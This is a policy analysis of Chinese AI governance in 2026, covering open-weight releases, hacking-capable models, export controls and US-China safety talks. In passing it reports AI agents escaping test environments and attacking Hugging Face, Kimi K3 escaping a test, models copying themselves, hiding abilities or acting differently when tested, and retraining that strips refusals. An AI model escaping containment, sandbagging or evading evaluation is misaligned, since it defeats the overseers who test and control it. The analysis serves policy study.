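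Work on agents has moved faster. China has issued a standard for identifying them, GB/Z 185-2026, whose prefix marks it as guidance. In July, TC260 published its guide to deploying agents. On 18 September, four days after the framework, it asked for comments on a second guide, on developing them securely. Neither guide is compulsory, but the standard on agent safety would be.

So far, the provisions that have become standards or detailed guides mostly cover things an inspector can check directly, such as whether a video carries a label, a company has reported an incident or an agent has an identity. Inspectors cannot yet check whether a model is hiding its abilities, because researchers have no reliable test for it. TC260 could still require companies to keep logs that agents cannot alter and to report every escape from a test environment.

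## 2026: the dispute over releasing model weights

Webster thinks some foreign observers read too much into Xi's call for "open source and openness" in Shanghai when they concluded that China would keep publishing powerful models whatever the risk. Xi's next point was about keeping AI controllable, and together the two points repeat his formula that development and security deserve equal weight. The phrase "open source and openness" was also nine years old, so repeating it committed Xi to very little, while dropping it would have signalled a change of policy.

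Other parts of the government were more cautious. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the economic planner tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. Chinese experts who wanted limits mostly wanted them for the most capable models, so they had to work out which models should be restricted and who should decide.

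### Reasons to publish

China is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. They add that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. A company that publishes its weights gets free help from developers around the world, who improve the model on their own hardware. It also has fewer users to serve, which leaves more of its chips for training the next model. But outside developers do not supply computing power for that training, so publishing weights only partly makes up for the shortage.

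Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang estimates that matching one Nvidia chip takes four of Huawei's. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software that most AI developers write for. When a model's weights are public, Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips and software to it directly.

Other advocates focus on influence abroad. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Just Security. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, and Xu Lei argued in June that countries using these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. They called this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则). They may be too hopeful. The Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek V3, but outsiders learned this only by inspecting the configuration files. Anyone who can modify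 a model can also remove the norms that came with it.

In May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. A bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may suddenly lose access. With a Chinese closed model, the data stays in the country, but the supplier can still cut the bank off. A bank or an army unit that holds the weights can run the model on computers with no internet connection and train it further on secret data.

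Developers could get some of these benefits without publishing their weights, by supplying them privately to Huawei, the banks and the army. Only the arguments about outside help and foreign influence, and a third about inspection, require publication.

State television's Yuyuan Tantian account argued in October that public weights let research institutes and governments anywhere look for faults in a model and reproduce what others have found. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, it said, but testing one for dangers does not. The developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, made a similar argument about defence, writing that a world with open attack surfaces needs "an open shield". The best-known example supporting this argument is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July.

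Outsiders need good tests as well as public weights to inspect a model. In *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), an August podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the host, Xiao Qian, asked the legal scholar Chen Tianhao and the entrepreneur Li Xiaojian whether open models can be global public goods. They also discussed 60 system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model, and a "worrying" turn towards closed benchmarks. When a developer keeps its test questions secret, outsiders cannot check the score even if they have the weights.

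Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that the company kept its best model closed in 2024 but decided to publish after DeepSeek's R1, because publishing brings fame and some paying customers. He added that Americans will not trust a Chinese company's closed service. Larger firms are less committed to releasing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba withheld the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model, and Webster thinks it did so for business reasons, since a big cloud provider can serve the users itself. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8's "Max" version while seeking a share of revenue from other companies that host it.

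### Reasons to hold back

Gu, who called open weights a matter of sovereignty, also worried that nobody can take them back once they are released. TC260 had warned in 2025 that criminals could retrain open models, and since then the models had become much better at hacking.

The British AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models lag by four to seven months in offensive hacking. With that lag, a skill that first appeared in an American model in April would be free to download between August and November. Webster cites an analysis in which the American and British governments judged Chinese models "significantly behind" American ones at hacking. Both findings can be true, because models now improve a great deal in half a year. But the same analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A lag of a few months gives little protection to a hospital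 that has not patched its software, though it may reassure officials comparing China with America.

An evaluation by SaferAI, a French non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's best model in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Weak safeguards make little difference to a skilled attacker, who could remove strong ones from a downloaded copy anyway, but they matter more when the user has no skill and can get help without removing anything.

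Some attackers already use open tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. There is less evidence on biology, and the Chinese argument for limits there is based mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the hardware to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. This is a fair point about hostile states but less convincing about criminals, who can rent servers and do serious damage to a company or a city without threatening China as a whole.

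### Three tiers and a negative list

Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed the most developed Chinese scheme at the court's roundtable in May. He wanted developers to file basic and general-purpose open technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not release core technology related to national security, or would release it only within strict limits.

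Suppose a company has trained a large model that writes excellent code. If regulators class it as general-purpose, the company files a description and publishes the weights, perhaps in the same week. If they class it as frontier technology, assessors test it first. A useful assessment would imitate a criminal by retraining the model to remove its refusals and then asking it to break into a test network. If the model succeeded, the company might have to remove some training data, postpone the release or cancel it. If regulators decided the model affected national security, the company would keep the weights private or share them only with a few approved laboratories.

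Someone has to choose the tier before the assessment, though, and the danger may become clear only during it, so the company would need to run some of the tests before filing. The meaning of "frontier" also changes over time. A model that needs an assessment in 2026 will look ordinary by 2028, but it will be just as good at attacking an unpatched computer. After a general-purpose model is published, other people may also retrain it until it belongs in a higher tier.

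Chen's top tier also combines technology that affects national security because it is dangerous, such as a model that can design a pathogen, with technology that does so because rivals would want it, such as a method for training models on fewer chips.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a negative list that would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons rule is fairly easy to defend, but the vulnerabilities rule would cover almost every good coding model, because finding a vulnerability is the first step in fixing it. Taken literally, the vulnerabilities rule would have stopped the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

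Other legal scholars had already laid the groundwork for tiered regulation. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Model Law, wrote about the governance of open-source models in 2024. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law wrote with He Jiaxin in 2025 about legal safeguards for "responsible innovation" in open-source AI. Cheung and Wang count Zhou and Zhang Linghan among the supporters of tiered regulation, along with Zhang Huibin, who also wants Chinese models to spread Chinese rules abroad. He evidently considers promoting most models compatible with restricting a few. According to Concordia AI, new expert drafts of an AI law were circulating by October. Like the Model Law, these drafts have no legal force.

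### The ministry's meetings and Kimi K3

In June, before most of the public had heard of the question, the commerce ministry began holding closed-door meetings about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) stressed in July that officials had decided nothing, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Cheung and Wang add that officials suggested using the National Security Law against people who leak or steal AI technology.

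On 16 July, with these talks under way, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web design code, a first for a Chinese model. Moonshot offered the model as a service first and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Officials thus had eleven days to see Kimi K3's capabilities and intervene, but they let the release go ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed it.

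Some analysts had expected more caution. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might find models as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos unfit for release, "especially in open form". Beijing had also delayed models before. Matt Sheehan recalls in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the generative AI rules. Companies still submit a set of tests, mostly on political and social content. Sheehan thinks this system could handle hacking risks about as smoothly as any country's could.

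### Two companies hold something back

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. No rule yet required the delay. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

Z.ai's own test results explain its caution. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 but still below both American models. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the documentation describes these skills as "emergent" and says they developed faster than expected. But Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so it had less reason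 to be surprised than "emergent" suggests.

The weights appeared on 28 August. The two-week delay probably helped defenders more than it improved the model's safeguards. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and each repair made before the release leaves attackers with one less vulnerability to exploit. Two weeks is still short, because many organisations take longer than that to install an update. Users can try to undo any hardening of the model itself, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the published weights.

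Z.ai also changed its licence. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) explains that companies hosting the model for others must pass a Z.ai safety review if their revenue exceeds a set level. This gives Z.ai some influence over large, visible businesses but not over criminals, who will not apply for a review.

In October, Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing data related to hacking from both the training text and the practice tasks. TC260 had recommended the same precaution for weapons data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The 9.5-point loss is modest, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that its score on one key benchmark was only a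 few points below that of Anthropic's Mythos 5. General coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, seems to account for much of a model's hacking ability. An attacker with suitable data could also still teach the model what it missed.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. This does limit what Moonshot can release, but the limit rises whenever a closed American model gets better at hacking.

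### The October export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. They invited comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

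One duty in the ministries' announcement took effect at once, requiring companies to register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, license its use there or let a foreign owner take it over. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, stresses that registering an export is different from getting a licence for one. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) therefore slightly overstates what happened by calling it approval. Its source, Yuyuan Tantian, had written that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration, then published and licensed their models abroad.

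The ministries propose to restrict a large model's core technology, including its weights, if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or use. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs took about a fifth as many calculations. Only four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

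The parameter limit is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 worried its own developer, but it has about 744 billion parameters, well under the limit. The ministries could still restrict it for its ranking, or under a separate item on AI that finds software vulnerabilities. But the ranking condition is vague, because organisations rank models differently, and ChinaTalk notes that a place in the top ten on a single narrow measure might be enough.

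A restricted model would face different treatment depending on how it reaches a foreign user. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the main cases to Xinhua:

| How a foreign user gets the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Uses it over the internet, on the developer's servers | Not a technology export |
| Runs a lightweight version on a local device | Not a technology export |
| Uses a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, for which the developer can get an automatic licence |
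| Uses a copy that the developer installs on other servers abroad | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Downloads published weights | The developer gets an automatic licence to publish; technology already public falls outside the controls |

A developer would thus find it easier to release its weights publicly than to install them for one foreign customer. The arrangement makes sense only if the ministry values open releases for their own sake. It also encourages companies to publish early, because models released before the rules take effect are exempt.

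How easily companies could publish depends on what "automatic licence" (自动许可) means. The spokesperson said companies could basically export as soon as they reported. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, points out that China has no established automatic licensing procedure for technology, and that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. His example is DeepInfer, a program for running models faster, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. It might need a licence because the draft covers tools that speed up restricted models, and one model that DeepInfer supports topped a popular usage ranking.

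Colville expects the ministries to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that they could later use the licences to delay or block one. Concordia AI subtitled its newsletter on the controls "not the end of open weight". Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing has made clear it can stop the outflow but is not doing so now.

### Leaked technology and dangerous models

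The October proposals stem from fears that foreign rivals will obtain valuable Chinese technology and that someone will use a model to do harm. These fears call for different rules. If officials feared only leakage, they would restrict a clever but harmless training method and ignore an old model that helps people write viruses. If they feared only misuse, they would restrict the model rather than the method, and would worry as much about criminals in China as about those abroad.

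The commerce ministry spoke mainly about misuse. Its spokesperson said that non-state groups could use AI that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. The Hong Kong news service etnet carried a fuller text, in which the spokesperson also mentioned AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and the need to keep it under human control, both phrases from Xi's July speech. In the same text, the spokesperson offered to work with other countries on the risks of proliferation and loss of control.

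But many of the 23 items, such as the design of AI chips and of high-speed connections between them, have little to do with misuse. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking and training data as protecting state security. It also thinks the draft was influenced by Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, an attempt that Beijing reversed. Under the draft, a similar deal would need an export licence. The ministry calls the revision routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the proposals are "more than routine maintenance", because they target industries where China has a growing edge.

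Free online access to restricted models is more consistent with the fear of leakage, because foreign customers can use a model without holding its weights. Foreign criminals can use it too, but the developer can at least watch for abuse and block their accounts.

The clearest measures against misuse are in the prohibited category. By Colville's account, it covers AI that is very successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping isolated test environments or copying itself. The last two abilities also worry researchers who study loss of control. If the final list keeps them, exporting such technology would be illegal even as an open release, because the automatic licence for open releases applies only to restricted technology. Companies could still build and use such systems inside China, where an escape would be just as dangerous. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control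 Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the scope of the controls remains unsettled, so it is unclear whether a general model that happens to be good at hacking would count.

The draft broadly resembles Chen Bing's scheme, with tiers for free exports, licensed exports and a ban. It differs most in the middle tier, where Chen wanted a security assessment before publication but the ministries offer an automatic licence. A company could therefore publish a restricted model without anyone outside the company testing it first. According to CNAS, the lack of reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities is a practical obstacle to anything stricter.

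### Why Beijing has not stopped the releases

In August, Webster reasoned that the government must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because he assumes it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. The events of the autumn allow a partial test of his explanations.

Webster doubts that the Party will act once dissidents can use open models against it, as foreign observers often expect. He argues that people in China have to pass identity checks to reach a large audience online, and that the authorities watch what they post. He also mentions the models' political training, but this is a weaker barrier because users can remove it like any other safeguard. The October draft supports his view, since it controls what leaves the country and does not stop a Chinese dissident from downloading a Chinese model.

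Webster thought the risk of hacking might one day outweigh the case for open releases, but did not yet. Webster argues that an attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model. China was also vulnerable to foreign spies before these models existed. The argument about skill gets weaker as AI agents take over more of the work. Concern had evidently grown two months after Webster's assessment, when the ministries drafted a rule that would ban exports of the most dangerous hacking technology but make open releases easy to license.

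A demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon might alarm leaders more. Webster notes that they could then require developers to filter training data, as Moonshot did for hacking, rather than ban publication. There is little evidence either way so far. Colville's list of the AI items in the October draft includes hacking but not biology.

Webster's most interesting explanation is that China benefits from following closely behind. If advanced AI produces an unexpected danger, it will probably appear in an American model first, and Beijing can then block similar Chinese releases. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* confirms that evaluations still put Chinese models months behind. The July break-in also fits this explanation, since American agents caused it and TC260 used it as an example in its framework within two months.

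Officials began work on the October draft in the first half of 2026 and had not finished by early December. Open models trail in hacking by four to seven months, about as long as the drafting had taken, so a dangerous capability developed in an American laboratory could appear in a freely downloadable model before China had a rule against it. An informal order would be much faster, and the ministry was already in touch with the leading companies. But the order would have to come before the weights were uploaded, and officials would have to recognise the danger from what an American company chose to disclose.

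The government may also see no reason to abandon open release while it is working. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes open weights as a geopolitical position for China, with roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now built on Chinese ones. Open source was the key theme of the CAC's World Internet Conference in early November. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* had cautioned in December 2025 that government support for open models might not last.

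Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights. Based on the government's response to COVID-19, she expects it would block further releases without disclosing what had happened. That would be a poor response for open weights, because copies already abroad would keep running and their users would need to know what had gone wrong.

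## September–December 2026: the answer to American calls for a slowdown

Beijing did not stop open releases after the July break-in, but the incident helped convince Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American AI company Anthropic, that AI was advancing too fast. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the whole industry to make models more capable at a slower pace. Within two days China's foreign ministry and two state newspapers had replied with hostility. But later that month Xi visited Washington, where, according to the White House, he and Donald Trump set up a regular dialogue on AI.

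### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors, and he thought this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The break-in also alarmed him. OpenAI's agents had done little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents.

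Amodei thought the pause that others called for in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

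The plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that they could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

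Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. He wrote that pacing would buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could therefore read the essay both as a warning about a danger to everyone and as a plan to keep China behind the United States.

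### The first replies

On 13 September the Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. On 14 September a China Daily editorial described the calls for moderation by Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared them to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA collected these responses.

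Amodei's third step is coordination with countries such as China, so the charge of exclusion is not quite fair. But China Daily's comparison is accurate about the order of the steps, since democratic countries would write the standards in the second step and China would be invited to discuss them in the third. Chinese officials had complained for years about other countries writing AI rules without them, so they would probably have objected to this order even if they shared all of Amodei's fears.

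The Global Times also argued, more practically, that leaving China out would increase the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control. If Chinese laboratories cannot learn how American agents escaped a test environment, they may have to find out for themselves. This is a good reason to share safety information, which a country can do without slowing its AI development.

The replies were mostly about Amodei's motives, but China's experts largely agreed with his two reasons. TC260 released the third edition of its safety framework, which includes both concerns, on the day of Guo's remark, and Guo cited it a day later. On the Trivium China Podcast, the firm's Kendra Schaefer offers a way to reconcile these statements. She thinks Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

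Washington rejected the proposal too. Schaefer recalls that the Trump administration refused to regulate the pace of AI and said that the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not doing so. Each government could thus cite the other as a reason not to slow down, without having to test whether the other would follow if it went first.

### Who defines safety

The fullest version of the Chinese argument appeared before the proposal, in a long essay on Anthropic that state television's Yuyuan Tantian account published on 30 August and ChinaTalk translated in part. It portrays the company as a tool of Washington's AI arms race. According to the essay, Amodei and others in the new technology elite combine a belief in AGI with talk of democracy to justify deciding humanity's future from Silicon Valley. The writer calls this "American disease" (美国病) and argues that the greatest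 danger is these people's lack of self-doubt, because they sincerely believe that their safety standards are the world's.

The writer then asks readers to separate real threats to safety from ordinary competition. He or she complains that Washington treats Chinese models as threats because they are cheaper and more open, and that Anthropic presents its different treatment of users in different regions as a safety measure. If an American company can define the rules, the writer argues, its competitors will always be labelled "unsafe". The writer calls for a scientific definition that both countries can accept.

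This is the strongest of the Chinese arguments, partly because it could be true even if no one is lying. If Anthropic defined a safe model as one that its developer can withdraw, every open-weight model would count as unsafe, however well it behaved. Anthropic's Claude would be unsafe if Z.ai defined a safe model as one that outsiders can run and inspect for themselves. Both properties matter, and a company could sincerely hold the definition that suits its business.

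However, the essay doesn't distinguish complaints about price from complaints about openness. Openness affects how dangerous a model is, as TC260 acknowledges in its warnings about open models, while a low price has little to do with it. So part of what Yuyuan Tantian dismisses as a concern about competition is a safety problem by China's own official account.

Some Americans also distrust Amodei as a rule-maker. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

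A warning can still be true when the person giving it stands to gain from it. If a drug company says that a rival's medicine damages the liver, a regulator should suspect exaggeration and then test the medicine. Some of the evidence here comes from people who do not stand to gain from Anthropic's success. METR investigated the break-in independently, and TC260's drafters have no wish to protect an American company. Amodei's interests are a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but they do not affect whether agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese developers have interests too, since they gain customers if foreigners dismiss concerns about their models as protectionism.

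A shared definition could begin with behaviour that both sides already consider dangerous, such as a model escaping a test environment or copying itself. Engineers in both countries could run the same tests for this behaviour, but agreeing on who sees the results would be harder. Amodei wants independent monitors inside companies. China has not proposed this and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on the kind of technology that an American evaluator at DeepSeek would see, and Anthropic would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese evaluator. Each country might use its own evaluators and a common set of tests, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

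### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. Schaefer counts it among the many Chinese responses, but a minister's essay usually takes more than a day to write and approve, so Chen was probably joining an argument that had already begun. According to Schaefer, Chen warned that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, touched on some of the existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy.

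Chen lists the risks in an order that matches his ministry's responsibilities. As Channing Lee noticed, he begins with political security. An alignment researcher would more likely begin with a system's goals, whereas a counter-espionage official first asks who might use it against the state. Such an official would worry as much about a perfectly obedient model used by a foreign intelligence service as about a disobedient one.

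Chen called for AI *anquan* to be strengthened comprehensively. This seems to mean better defences and supervision at home, and he did not suggest that China should develop AI more slowly. Yet a slowdown in the United States would delay the kind of model he fears. If Anthropic spent another six months on safety before training a successor to Mythos, Chinese banks and power companies would have six more months to repair their software. Chen's concerns therefore give China a reason to welcome an American slowdown, even if it rejects one for itself.

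### Does a follower meet the dangers later?

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were debating. The Korea Times quoted him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips to Chinese developers, so Xu has a commercial interest of his own, and his claim needs testing in the same way as Amodei's.

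He is right that some dangers depend on a model's ability. A model that cannot find a flaw in a program cannot break into a company by exploiting one. The most alarming cases of 2026 involved American models, and open models still trailed the leading models in offensive hacking.

Amodei said something similar about the models of 2023, which he thought were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But Chinese models in 2026 are far more capable than any model was then, and their developers are evidently encountering some of the risks already. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has got out of a test environment, and a DeepSeek paper co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

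Danger also depends on what people let a model do. During the OpenClaw craze, people readily handed over their files and passwords. A mediocre model with access to a hospital's computers could do more harm than a brilliant one in a sealed laboratory, and China is promoting agents energetically. Foreign models could also endanger China before its own companies build anything as dangerous. Chen's essay is largely about this risk. An attacker can use an American model against a Chinese power station even if no Chinese model is as good.

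A follower does have one advantage, the advance warning that Webster described. If Chinese models are six months behind, Chinese developers have roughly six months after an American accident to change their tests and safeguards. Reducing the gap to two months would leave them only two months. Following Xu's advice would therefore shorten this warning to gain experience that is partly available already. OpenAI and the independent investigators of the July break-in both published their reports in Chinese, so engineers in Hangzhou could study the failure without repeating it.

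### Support for cooperation

Chinese experts who wanted to work with the United States generally argued for talks and common rules, and said less about the pace of development. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. This agreement makes cooperation easier than the editorials suggest, though different rankings can still lead to very different laws.

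After the leaders' summit in May, AI Safety in China summarised a Chinese analysis that made a fuller case for cooperation. The analysis cited Mythos as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing and warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and influence to lead other countries towards effective governance. The two countries train most of the leading models, so an agreement that left out either of them would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

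A commentary from Tsinghua CISS urged both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose. It noted that Liang of DeepSeek and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie had recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. A more patient view from Fudan University was that a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue would come before any breakthrough.

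Others doubted that the United States was in a position to lead. In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported that many Chinese experts and people in the industry were still focused on more immediate matters such as chip restrictions, model filing and copyright. Many felt that China already had a fairly complete system of AI governance, while the United States lacked even a basic federal framework. Some argued that if Washington was really worried about frontier AI, it should start by regulating its own companies.

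They had a point about federal law, but the number of Chinese rules is a poor measure of how well those rules cover this danger. As NDTV noted, companies must register their models but need not test whether the models can help with biological weapons. A Chinese developer could comply with every binding rule and still know little about how its model would behave when it detected a test.

Amodei partly answered the complaint in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then the White House had also encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators, in an agreement it called the Accord on Super Intelligence. But Amodei's position on China had not changed. He wanted to coordinate on safety while "holding the line on export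 controls", and he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The essay offered little reassurance to anyone in Beijing who suspected that pacing was meant to preserve an American lead.

### From Geneva to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue

The two governments had already tried talking about AI once, in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the meeting produced no meaningful progress and that China sent a delegation led by foreign ministry officials instead of technical experts. The Trump administration initially had no interest in another round. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior members of the administration mocked the idea of AI safety. He thinks Mythos changed their minds by showing that dangerous abilities already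 existed.

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was a protocol on safety practices that would keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors, according to the news digest ClawdBytes (2026). He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are in the lead". His claim is at odds with the view of those Chinese experts who thought China was ahead in governance. On 1 June a *People's Daily* commentary welcomed the idea of cooperation but attached conditions, as the title of Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) indicates.

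Bessent had suggested that the talks could start within four to eight weeks. In mid-September they were still only expected. On 20 September, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations, and the two sides also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end.

Holding both sets of talks together was convenient because the same senior officials were already present, but it also made it easier to trade safety for something else. Yuyuan Tantian had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The article recommended keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest and aiming only for each side to learn what the other fears and how it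 is responding.

The Chinese suspicion has some basis in American proposals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements to place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Chinese negotiators would notice that only the American constraints are described as modest.

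At the Washington summit a few days later, the talks became the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The term does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

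Neither leader proposed a slowdown. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Beijing did not immediately comment on the American account of what the leaders had agreed, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

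### What an incident channel could do

If agents escaped from a test in California and got into the computers of a Chinese port, it would look to the port's staff like an attack by a foreign government. American officials could call early to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion, identify the model and list the passwords the agents had copied. This could prevent retaliation and help the port's engineers respond. A call from Beijing would be equally useful if a Chinese agent escaped.

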